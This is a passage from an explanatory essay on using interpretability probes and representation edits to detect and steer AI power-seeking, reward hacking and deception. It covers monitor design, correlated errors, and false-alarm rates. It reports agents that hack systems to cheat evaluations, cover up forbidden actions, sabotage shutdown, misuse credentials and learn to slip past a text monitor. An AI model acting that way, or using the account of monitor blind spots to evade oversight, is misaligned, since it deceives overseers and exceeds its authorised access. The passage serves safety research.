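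These results support the premise that behaviour on tests can mislead, but they don't establish that internal measurements do better. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he calls that reasoning "an isolated demand for rigor" because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability tools, which also make errors, fail too. He also lists ways to make behavioural tests harder to pass, such as editing a model's chain of thought so that it appears to have concluded it isn't being evaluated, or questioning many copies of a model that can't coordinate their answers.

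If the two administrators would act differently in some situation, their weights must differ, but a researcher may not be able to see the difference in their activations during tests. Both models might represent "this is a test" equally strongly, since a compliant model can recognise a test just as well as an opportunistic one. A high score from a probe for evaluation awareness would therefore not tell them apart. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, the informative step was changing the representation and watching what the model did, which is a behavioural test with an internal intervention added.

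### Power-seeking without a concept of power

Suppose a third agent handles 40 administrative jobs in a month. Each job needs three permissions, but the agent asks for five because broader requests lead to fewer errors. It never gives a permission back, and nobody revokes any. By the end of the month, it could hold 200 permissions, including 80 that no job needed. Like the agent that used a colleague's password to finish a backup, it might represent each step only as a way around an error. A probe for power-seeking could then give all 40 jobs low scores and correctly reflect what the model represented each time.

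This is a serious objection to the premise that a power-seeking model represents what it is doing. Human decisions are often like this too. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) give the example of a driver who can't say why they chose one parking spot over the next one, because countless subconscious factors contributed. They write that it is only "an assumption" that AI reasoning follows specific processes a person could grasp. In the example of the 200 permissions, part of the cause is also outside the model, because the employer never revokes access. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues more generally that an agent and its environment may affect each other in such complex ways that the most efficient way to predict the agent's behaviour is to run it in that exact environment.

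The objection is much weaker against the opportunistic model. That model behaves one way when it would get caught and another way when it wouldn't, so something in its computation has to differ between the two situations. Let Z be whether the model could get away with taking access, and let h be all its activations at one layer. The model computes its output from h, so h must carry at least as much information about Z as the output does:

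I(Z; h) ≥ I(Z; output)

If the model's behaviour reliably depends on Z, then so do its activations. A model therefore can't adapt its behaviour to the chance of being caught without carrying information related to that chance. The inequality does not guarantee that this information lies along a single direction, or that a person would recognise it. We also can't use it to conclude anything about tests alone, where the output never varies.

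So the premise holds best for strategic power-seeking, which is also where behavioural tests are least reliable. It is weakest for gradual accumulation, but a developer can catch much of that without interpretability by counting the permissions on the account.

### Tracing circuits or reading directions

Even if the information is there, researchers have to find it, and they disagree about how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a model's computation from its parts. Amodei gives the example of a model asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin. Researchers call a connected group of features like this a circuit. Amodei hopes this work will eventually lead to a "brain scan" that is likely to reveal many kinds of problems in a model,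 including power-seeking and tendencies to deceive.

The feature catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet had over 30 million entries, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. At a billion concepts, the catalogue would cover about 3 per cent, or closer to 1 per cent counting only the roughly 12 million features that Templeton and colleagues saw activate in their sample. Amodei also concedes that even with a complete catalogue, we would still have to work out how to use it to reduce risk.

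Hendrycks and Hiscott think the project is misguided in principle. They argue that a model is a complex system like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, while a paragraph that a person could hold in mind takes up less than a kilobyte, so an explanation of that length would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. Compression on that scale would keep the general patterns and lose the edge cases, where risks often arise.

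They also point to the record:

- In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one clear pattern, but on a different dataset the pattern vanished.
- A 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model took months to identify the components involved in one task, and their performance declined when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

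Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend a top-down approach, which starts from patterns across many neurons and the concepts they represent. This approach is called representation engineering. Zou and colleagues used it to find their power and utility directions, and Hendrycks is one of its developers. He and Hiscott note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part.

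The five-premise argument does not depend on analysing circuits. A developer who only wants to know whether an agent is exceeding its permissions can ignore most of what the model computes, so the terabyte comparison is a weaker objection to a narrow monitor than to a full explanation. But the point about edge cases also applies to the top-down approach. A concept direction is itself an extreme compression, a few thousand numbers computed from perhaps a hundred examples. The immorality indicator failed on an edge case when it responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. Top-down methods also start from a concept somebody has chosen, which limits their use in finding goals that nobody expected.

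Recent work gives some reason to think Hendrycks and Hiscott were too pessimistic about understanding a model's parts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits the belief that single neurons are mostly uninterpretable mixtures. An OpenAI project he started found in 2023 that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he counted have one main job and that he can't yet explain about 2 to 4 per cent. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

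The practical gain for safety work has so far been smaller. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether individual neurons in open models could detect harmful text without further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so an interpretable neuron is not always the best detector of the concept it represents. Using the neurons to steer behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

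### New situations and further training

The difficulty with dangerous inputs affects internal methods too. A probe has to work when a model has a real opportunity to seize power, but no developer has labelled examples of such opportunities. Developers instead calibrate the probe on staged or fictional cases and have to hope that the same direction matters in a real one.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues predicted that probes based on sparse autoencoders would transfer better than ordinary probes, because probes built from interpretable features would depend on the concept and not on accidents of the training data. They report that this prediction "by and large seems to have been false". The result concerns one family of methods, and ordinary probes may transfer well enough for some purposes, but it removes a natural reason for optimism about transfer.

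Further training raises a separate problem, because it changes the model that researchers calibrated the probe on. Shone and Dunlap found some encouraging evidence that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already have. They compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including models deliberately given hidden flaws, with those of the original versions. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In such cases, evidence of the knowledge can remain inside the model after its behaviour changes.

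It would be unwise to rely on this in general. Training pressure can make internal signals less informative.

To preserve the value of internal readings, Amodei proposes treating interpretability as a test set. In machine learning, developers fit a model to a training set and measure its performance on a separate test set. If they also train on the test set, a good score no longer means much. Amodei wants the usual alignment methods to serve as the training set and interpretability as the independent check. Developers of important models should therefore be very hesitant to train directly on internal readings. They should also avoid consulting the readings too often when deciding how to change training, because each decision leaks a little information about the check into the model.

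Repeating an internal check until a model passes makes the check less reliable. Suppose a flawed model has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a developer retrains the model and checks up to ten versions without fixing the flaw, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The developer would then release a flawed model that had passed the check.

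This advice is in tension with Amodei's own medical analogy, in which a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to follow the treatment. A developer who uses scans to guide changes to a model makes them less useful as a test. Using separate probes, trained on different data, for diagnosis and the final check would help, but only if they don't fail on the same cases.

### When two monitors miss the same cases

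Suppose a text monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful attempts, and a probe on the model's activations also misses 10 per cent. The developer raises an alarm if either one does. An attempt gets through only if both miss it, and the probability of that is

P(both miss) = P(text monitor misses) × P(probe misses, given that the text monitor missed)

Consider a probe and another monitor that each miss 10 per cent of attempts. If their errors are independent, the probe misses 10 per cent of the attempts that the other monitor misses, so together they miss 1 per cent. If their errors coincide, the probe misses all of those attempts, so together they still miss 10 per cent and adding the probe catches nothing more.

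| Share of the text monitor's misses that the probe also misses | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful attempts |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent (independent errors) | 10 |
| 40 per cent | 40 |
| 70 per cent | 70 |
| 100 per cent (errors coincide) | 100 |

A probe's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its value. If the text monitor misses 10 per cent of attempts, a probe that independently misses 30 per cent brings the joint miss rate down to 3 per cent. A probe that misses only 10 per cent overall, but 60 per cent of the attempts the text monitor misses, brings it down only to 6 per cent. To choose between them, a developer has to test both on attempts that the text monitor missed.

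Adding a second monitor also increases false alarms. If each monitor flags 1 per cent of harmless cases, and these errors are independent, the pair will flag about 2 per cent.

A probe's errors may be partly independent of a text monitor's. If a model keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning, a text monitor may miss them while a probe still detects them. But other causes of error affect both. An agent that acquires another permission each time it gets an error message produces ordinary text and may have ordinary activations. And if developers train a probe on a text monitor's verdicts, the probe may learn the monitor's mistakes.

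Nanda's main argument for interpretability is that he expects it to supply a "de-correlated signal". In the summary of his essay, he describes it as one layer of a "defence-in-depth strategy". He doesn't expect any current approach to be highly reliable against superintelligence, and he tentatively defines "highly reliable" as something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three monitors that each missed 10 per cent of attempts to cause one would together detect 99.9 per cent if their errors were independent. But if 2 per cent of attempts escaped all three for the same reason, the detection rate could not exceed 98 per cent, however many similar monitors the developer added. A model that chose its moment well might also make most of its attempts in the circumstances that all the monitors miss, which would lower the rate further.

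Nanda adds that proving a negative is very hard. A researcher who finds no circuit for deception may have missed one, and Nanda does not know whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough to rule that out. Amodei is more hopeful about how far the error rate can fall, but his test set, like Nanda's extra layer, depends on independence.

### Changed priorities at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

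Amodei's 2025 essay described a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that companies could slow down to let interpretability catch up. He has since reported a modest slowdown, saying in a November 2026 essay that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

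Google DeepMind's team responded to the same shortage of time by lowering its ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and moved to "pragmatic interpretability". They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately they rebuilt activations from few features. But nobody could say how small the error had to be, or what a slight improvement meant for safety. The team now ties each project to a proxy task, an objective measure of something that matters, such as whether researchers can suppress evaluation awareness during a test. It starts with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and develops new ones only when those fail. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes",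 which are simple and boring but work.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this rule will crowd out efforts to understand models. Interpretability has drawbacks that text-based methods don't, so the projects that do well in the comparison will be those that improve a score, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. The objection is strongest for auditing, where the next important problem may be one that nobody has written a task for. For a developer choosing a monitor this year, it is hard to argue against comparing the options with simpler methods.

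Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models' mechanisms, but over the past year has turned to work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that more of a model's reasoning may now happen without appearing in its written output.

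Another reason is the growing need to investigate real misbehaviour. In his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world scenarios. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have since carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such an incident usually know what the model did, but need to find out why. The model may have sought access for later use, mistaken a real system for a test, or only tried to finish its task, and the same transcript can be consistent with all three.

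## Monitoring a concept while the model works

A monitor can raise an alarm before a model's action takes effect, whereas an incident investigation starts from a finished transcript. Much recent work on monitors concerns reward hacking, or earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend, such as by deleting a test that a program fails. Reward hacking can also involve gaining unauthorized access. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

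To build a monitor, a developer chooses a concept, collects labelled examples, picks a layer of the model, scores the tokens, combines the scores, sets a threshold and decides what happens when the monitor raises an alarm. Labelling mistakes are the hardest to notice, because the test data usually contains the same mistakes.

### Choosing examples and labels

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing its program. The trick works only if the remaining tests pass, but the agent has done the same thing either way. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a monitor should learn only from successful tricks or from failed ones too.

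They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to solve programming problems over up to three rounds of writing code and seeing test results. Their prompts encouraged shortcuts. In one version, the model could edit the tests, and its only goal was to make the program print "ALL PASS". Another model, GPT-5.4, labelled 136,900 of the runs. A rule labelled the rest harmless because they had failed without changing the tests. A human auditor, helped by a language model, checked 305 runs and agreed with 97 per cent of the labels.

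Where the agent could edit the tests, only 333 of 2,478 shortcut attempts in the test set counted as successful exploits. Detectors trained on successful exploits detected them well, with AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.99. On all attempts, successful or not, the same detectors had AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65. Most ranked attempts below honest runs because their training data had labelled failed attempts as harmless. Detectors trained on all attempts had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.998. The gap was much smaller on problems where the agent could not edit the tests. The result suggests that training data for a power-seeking detector should count failed attempts as positive examples, such as an agent trying a colleague's expired password.

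Jiang and colleagues calculate AUROC separately for each programming problem and then average the results. Otherwise, a probe could score well just by detecting which problems invite cheating. This effect can be large in the shortcut benchmark of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, where three of the seven tasks account for 73 of the 86 shortcuts. A classifier that only identified whether a run came from one of those three tasks would have an AUROC of about 0.72 across all 1,680 runs, but would do no better than chance within any single task.

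The developer also has to choose which tokens the probe may read and which examples to include. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for three behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception, they told the model that it was either honest or deceptive, then gave it the same unfinished fact, "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe read only the seven tokens of the fact, because a probe that read the instructions could have detected the word "deceptive". For sycophancy, or deferring to a user's false belief, 29 per cent of the negative examples were replies that agreed with a user who was right. A probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify those replies.

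There is no standard layer to monitor. Bajwa and Poesio chose layers by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest, and found that the best layer and the best training method both depended on the behaviour. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better for detection and the difference of means was better for steering, but the reverse was true for sycophancy. Jiang and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer. One of their monitors adds up the outputs of 88 small classifiers from 22 layers, and another joins the activations of two layers.

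A developer can also ask the model a question and read its activations at the answer. Jiang and colleagues compared their monitors with probes of this kind, appending "Did you respond truthfully?" and a fixed "Yes" to the agent's work. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) calls a similar method prompted probing and describes it as a simplified version, with labels, of Zou and colleagues' template. The extra question makes the concept explicit, but the model has to process more text. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, this method took about 31 to 33 milliseconds per run, compared with about 3 for a probe on activations the agent had already computed.

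### From token scores to one score

For each token j, a linear probe computes a score sⱼ = w·xⱼ from the activation xⱼ. The developer then needs a rule that turns n token scores into one score S for the whole text. Training then works as in logistic regression. With p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S + b))) as the predicted probability, it minimises

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

averaged over the examples, where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't.

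Suppose a text contains three suspicious tokens in a row, with scores of 4, 5 and 3, and every other token scores 0. The rules react very differently when the text gets longer:

| Rule | Formula for S | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| Last token (harmless here) | sₙ | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| Rolling window of 3 | highest mean of 3 neighbouring scores | 4 | 4 |
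| Maximum | highest sⱼ | 5 | 5 |

An attention probe learns a second vector q that decides how much each token counts. The weight of token j is

aⱼ = exp(q·xⱼ) / (exp(q·x₁) + … + exp(q·xₙ))

In the table, q·x is 2 for the suspicious tokens and 0 for the harmless ones, so each suspicious token gets about 7.4 times the weight. That is enough for the suspicious tokens to outweigh the harmless ones in a short text, but the long text has 997 harmless tokens, which together outweigh its three suspicious ones.

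The maximum score doesn't shrink as a text gets longer, but a longer text has more chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time, and a text of 900,000 tokens about 59 per cent of the time. Averaging scores over a rolling window is a compromise, because a single odd token triggers an alarm only if its score is high enough to lift the window's average above the threshold.

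### Gemini's probes on unfamiliar traffic

Google DeepMind ran into these problems when it built probes to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Harmless requests can look very similar to harmful ones. For example, a student might ask how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, or a programmer might ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in their own code.

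The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, using activations from one middle layer of the model. They then tested the probes on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These prompts were mostly harmless code, with an attack request at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code. The tests also included conversations that gradually turned malicious and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

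| Probe | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Gradual attacks missed (%) | Rewritten attacks missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Rolling window with attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
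| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 35.5 |

The moving average in the third row starts at m₀ = 0 and updates at every token using the formula mⱼ = 0.5sⱼ + 0.5mⱼ₋₁. The rolling window covers ten tokens and uses attention weights within each window. All the attention probes here first pass activations through a small neural network and have several sets of weights.

The ordinary attention probe missed 10 per cent of short attacks and 88 per cent of long ones, so testing it only on short prompts would not have revealed the problem. Training on long prompts fixed this but cost 22 times as much. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without any long training examples, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for further experiments. But it solved only the problem of length, and still missed about a quarter of the gradual attacks and over 40 per cent of the rewritten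 ones.

Part of the reason for these misses is where the researchers set the thresholds. They chose the threshold τ that minimised a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data:

τ* = the τ that minimises Σ wᵢEᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

Each Eᵢ is the error rate on one dataset. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions, so a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. A company with few attackers and many ordinary users has good reason to choose such weights. A developer might accept far more false alarms when monitoring an agent that could disable its own oversight.

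The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, which is good evidence that such monitors are practical. But these probes detect requests in users' prompts, whereas a monitor for power-seeking would have to read the tokens the model produces while it acts. Kramár and colleagues leave probes on outputs to future work.

### Rare events and second checks

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are power-seeking. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of these raises 90 true alarms. If its false positive rate is 1 per cent, it also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless actions, so fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms is true.

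In general, if a share π of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a share r of them, and its false positive rate is f, then

share of alarms that are true = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 90 | about 1,000 | 8 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 90 | about 100 | 47 per cent |

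The last row would be manageable but is optimistic, because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms usually means missing more true cases. Such a low false positive rate is also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, a developer would need to test the monitor on about 30,000 harmless cases with no false alarms, and these cases would have to resemble the traffic the monitor will run on. A high AUROC doesn't establish this, because it averages over all thresholds and only a tiny fraction of them have a false positive rate this low.

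False positives become a bigger problem at the scale of real use. Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. A false positive rate of 1 per cent on that many harmless transcripts would produce about 4.8 million false alarms.

Developers therefore pass alarms to a second check that takes more computation, such as a language model that reads the whole transcript. In the example with a 1 per cent false positive rate, the second check would run on 10,089 actions, about 1 per cent of the total. If it confirmed 95 per cent of the true alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, people would have to review about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones. The ten power-seeking actions that the probe missed would never reach the second check, which is a reason to set the probe's threshold low and let the second check remove the extra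 false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and has a language model classify the rest. Their best combination of the selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8 per cent of cases to the language model and made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. If power-seeking is rare, even very high scores could be mostly false alarms, so a developer might remove the upper threshold and send those prompts to the language model too.

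The right response to a confirmed alarm depends on what the model is doing. If an agent is about to delete a backup, the system has to hold the command until the check finishes. If it is only reading a file it shouldn't, a log entry and a later review may be enough. Goodfire suggests pausing training runs where the probe detects reward hacking and looking for the broken environments or impossible tasks that encouraged it.

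### What reward-hacking probes detect

Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples include recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory when the instructions said to solve the problem independently. These differ a lot in seriousness. An honest agent might also recognise an evaluation, so a rate that counted recognition alone as hacking would be a poor measure of cheating.

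The researchers found a direction for reward hacking by taking the difference of means between activations on simple, synthetic code examples. They then searched internet text for the passages that most strongly activated it. One was about computer makers who design processors to be fast only when someone runs a speed test. Another was about a system that converted aerial photographs into maps and hid information it would need later in a nearly invisible signal. Neither passage is about a coding agent, so the direction appears to represent something more general than the training examples.

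Goodfire puts "know" in quotation marks when it writes that models know they are reward hacking. It means that the behaviour comes with a clear internal signal associated with concepts such as cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection. This is a much weaker claim than saying that a person knows they are cheating. The signal also appears when a model reads a passage about dishonest speed tests, even though the model isn't cheating. It could therefore mark any text that describes cheating, including the model's own code. A monitor could still use such a signal. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that chain-of-thought monitors miss, and that they work well beyond their training data.

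Jiang and colleagues measured error rates for a similar monitor. Their best version combines activation scores with simple features of the finished code, such as whether it contains the expected outputs. It caught 99 per cent of shortcuts at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. About a fifth of their test runs contained a shortcut, so at these rates only about 4 per cent of alarms would be false. But the model took shortcuts in only 0.9 per cent of runs when it was given a neutral prompt and problems with tests it could not edit. If the error rates stayed the same, just over half of alarms would then be false.

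A version that uses only activations can raise an alarm before the agent has finished writing. Three-quarters of the way through the final round, its AUROC was 0.949. On problems with fixed tests, it was only 0.716 a quarter of the way through. These figures come from replaying finished runs. The experiment did not record when each shortcut began, so an early alarm may still come after the agent has written the offending line.

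The monitor was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of cheating. When the researchers left test tampering out of the training data, the AUROC for detecting it fell to between 0.76 and 0.82. On a new set of programming tasks, the method for combining token scores that had done best in cross-validation reached an AUROC of only 0.634, while an attention probe reached 0.917. Cross-validation had therefore favoured the design that transferred worse, much as testing on short prompts would have favoured the wrong probe for Gemini.

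Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor in training, the practice Amodei warns about. They rewarded the model with R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the monitor's score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0.5, a shortcut that passes the tests with a monitor score of 1 still earns 0.5, more than an honest failure. With one version of the penalty, 81 per cent of passing solutions were still cheats, about the same as with no penalty. Setting λ to 2 or 10 reduced the share of cheats from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent, and the model produced more honest solutions.

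The researchers did not find that the model had learned to evade the activation probe. When they instead based the penalty on word frequencies in the code, the model learned to write shortcuts without telltale comments, and cheating returned. An activation probe not used in that training still flagged 96 per cent of the passing shortcuts, which supports keeping some monitors out of training as an independent check. However, the runs lasted at most 360 steps on a small model, and a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to evade the activation probe as well.

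### Did the model mean to deceive?

Some of the highest detection figures come from earlier probes for deception. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to write vulnerable code or insult the user whenever a certain trigger appeared. To find a direction in the models' activations, the researchers needed only a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers "yes" and "no". The probes reached AUROCs above 0.99 without any information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The explanation was that these models represent very prominently whether a prompt will make them misbehave. The result is therefore mainly evidence about models that were deliberately given a flaw.

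In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research studied deception without an implanted trigger. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on cases where a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Bajwa and Poesio, who reused the method, report that logistic regression was best at separating deceptive answers from unrelated transcripts.

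Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they would need to tell whether the models in these tests meant to deceive anyone. They focus on strategic deception, where a system tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A detector for it can be tested only on cases where we know whether the model was deceiving strategically, and a false statement in the transcript isn't enough to tell us.

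Simpler processes can produce behaviour that looks strategic. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what they expect their opponent to believe. To find out which of these a behaviour resembles, a researcher has to change the circumstances. A dog that keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner is probably following a habit. A sleeper agent's response to its trigger could also be a habit.

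Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. In one benchmark, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, with a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply begins "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". The benchmark counts the reply as dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider trading test has the same weakness because it casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

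Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They think the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If they are right, a researcher who labelled those answers as lies would be training a probe on honest statements.

They consider five ways around the problem, each of which helps only partly:

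| Approach | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes are false | The researcher still has to know what the model believes |
| Take labels from the chain of thought | Deception that the model does not write down counts as honest |
| Train a model to hold a known belief | The training may not have implanted the belief |
| Study agents in realistic settings | There are more possible explanations for what they do |
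| Hope that probes trained on simple cases transfer | Nobody can check without examples of strategic deception |

If we know what someone wants and what they did, we can often work out what they believed. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety. But we may not know what a language model wants or believes, so several explanations can fit the same action. A high AUROC on existing tests is therefore weak evidence that a deception probe would work on a model with a serious plan to deceive its developers, although the probe might still work.

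### Labels for power-seeking

Power-seeking is easier to label than deception in one respect. If an agent moves credits out of another team's budget, the account records the transfer, and a researcher can compare it with the written policy. Smith and colleagues also think agents' actions may be better evidence of their beliefs than conversation.

The agent's motive is as hard to establish as an intention to deceive. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which models often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, but a follow-up analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Similarly, an agent told that it is the chief administrator may believe it is allowed to use every account.

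A researcher could test why an agent uses a colleague's password by running the same job many times and varying whether the password would help. If the agent uses it in 12 of 20 runs when it would help and in 1 of 20 when it wouldn't, usefulness clearly matters to whether the agent uses it. But a habit of trying any available password after an error would produce the same pattern if errors occur only when the password would help. To separate habit from planning, the researcher could remove the error, offer access that has no use in the current job, and mention a later job where it would be valuable. An agent that took the access only after hearing about the later job would be much better evidence of strategic power-seeking. Testing a probe for strategic power-seeking would require a set of such cases and matched runs where the agent declined the access.

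Until researchers have such a set, it makes sense to monitor for the act itself, defined as trying to get access that the task and policy do not allow. Developers can label such attempts reliably, including failed ones. But activations may not contain everything the monitor needs, because the same command can be proper in one job and forbidden in another. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* similarly found that activation scores alone were not enough to prevent reward hacking by agents doing household and shopping tasks in text environments, and also considered the context of each decision. For an agent asking for administrator rights, that context includes the record of what its employer has approved.

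## Editing behaviour through a representation

Editing changes a model's computation directly, whereas a monitor affects behaviour only when someone acts on its alarm. For example, an edit might be meant to make an agent ask for access when it would otherwise have used a colleague's password. The four kinds of edit in the table differ in what they change and how long the change lasts. In the table, x is an activation, v is a concept direction of length 1, and c is a level that the researcher chooses.

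| Edit | New activation | How long it lasts | Result for (2.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | x + αv | While the operator keeps adding αv | (0.6, 0.4) if α = −2 |
| Ablation | x − (x·v)v | While the operator keeps removing the component | (0, 0.4) |
| Clamping a feature | x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ | While the operator holds the feature at c | (1, 0.4) if c = 1 |
| Training weights toward altered activations | Close to a target the trainer sets | Until someone retrains the model or removes the change | Depends on the target |

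Suppose a second prompt scores 1 on the same direction. Steering by −2 moves the two prompts to 0.6 and −1, which preserves the difference between them for later layers. Ablation sets both to 0 and clamping sets both to c, which erases the difference. This loss matters if the model needs the concept for its task. For example, an agent that reviews access requests has to identify those that would give someone too much control, and clamping its feature for power could make it worse at that job. Templeton and colleagues clamped the secrecy feature in their experiment.

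### Training weights toward altered activations

Steering, ablation and clamping all need extra code that runs alongside the model. Zou and colleagues developed low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), which builds the edit into the model's weights instead.

LoRRA starts from a direction computed separately for each text. The researchers run the same text under two opposed instructions, such as "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer", and subtract one activation from the other. Steering with these contrast vectors worked much better than steering with one fixed direction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a fixed direction raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model from 31.0 to 34.1 per cent, while contrast vectors raised it to 47.9. But contrast vectors more than triple the computation, because the model must also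 process each text under the extra instructions. LoRRA trains the model to produce similar activations without those instructions, and it reached 42.3 per cent with almost no extra computation per text.

The training freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. If W is a d × d weight matrix, the corrected matrix is W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, B and A together have 65,536 numbers to learn, compared with about 16.8 million in W. Zou and colleagues correct only the attention weights.

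For each text, and for each layer l they want to change, they set a target activation:

tₗ = hₗ + αcₗ + βvₗ

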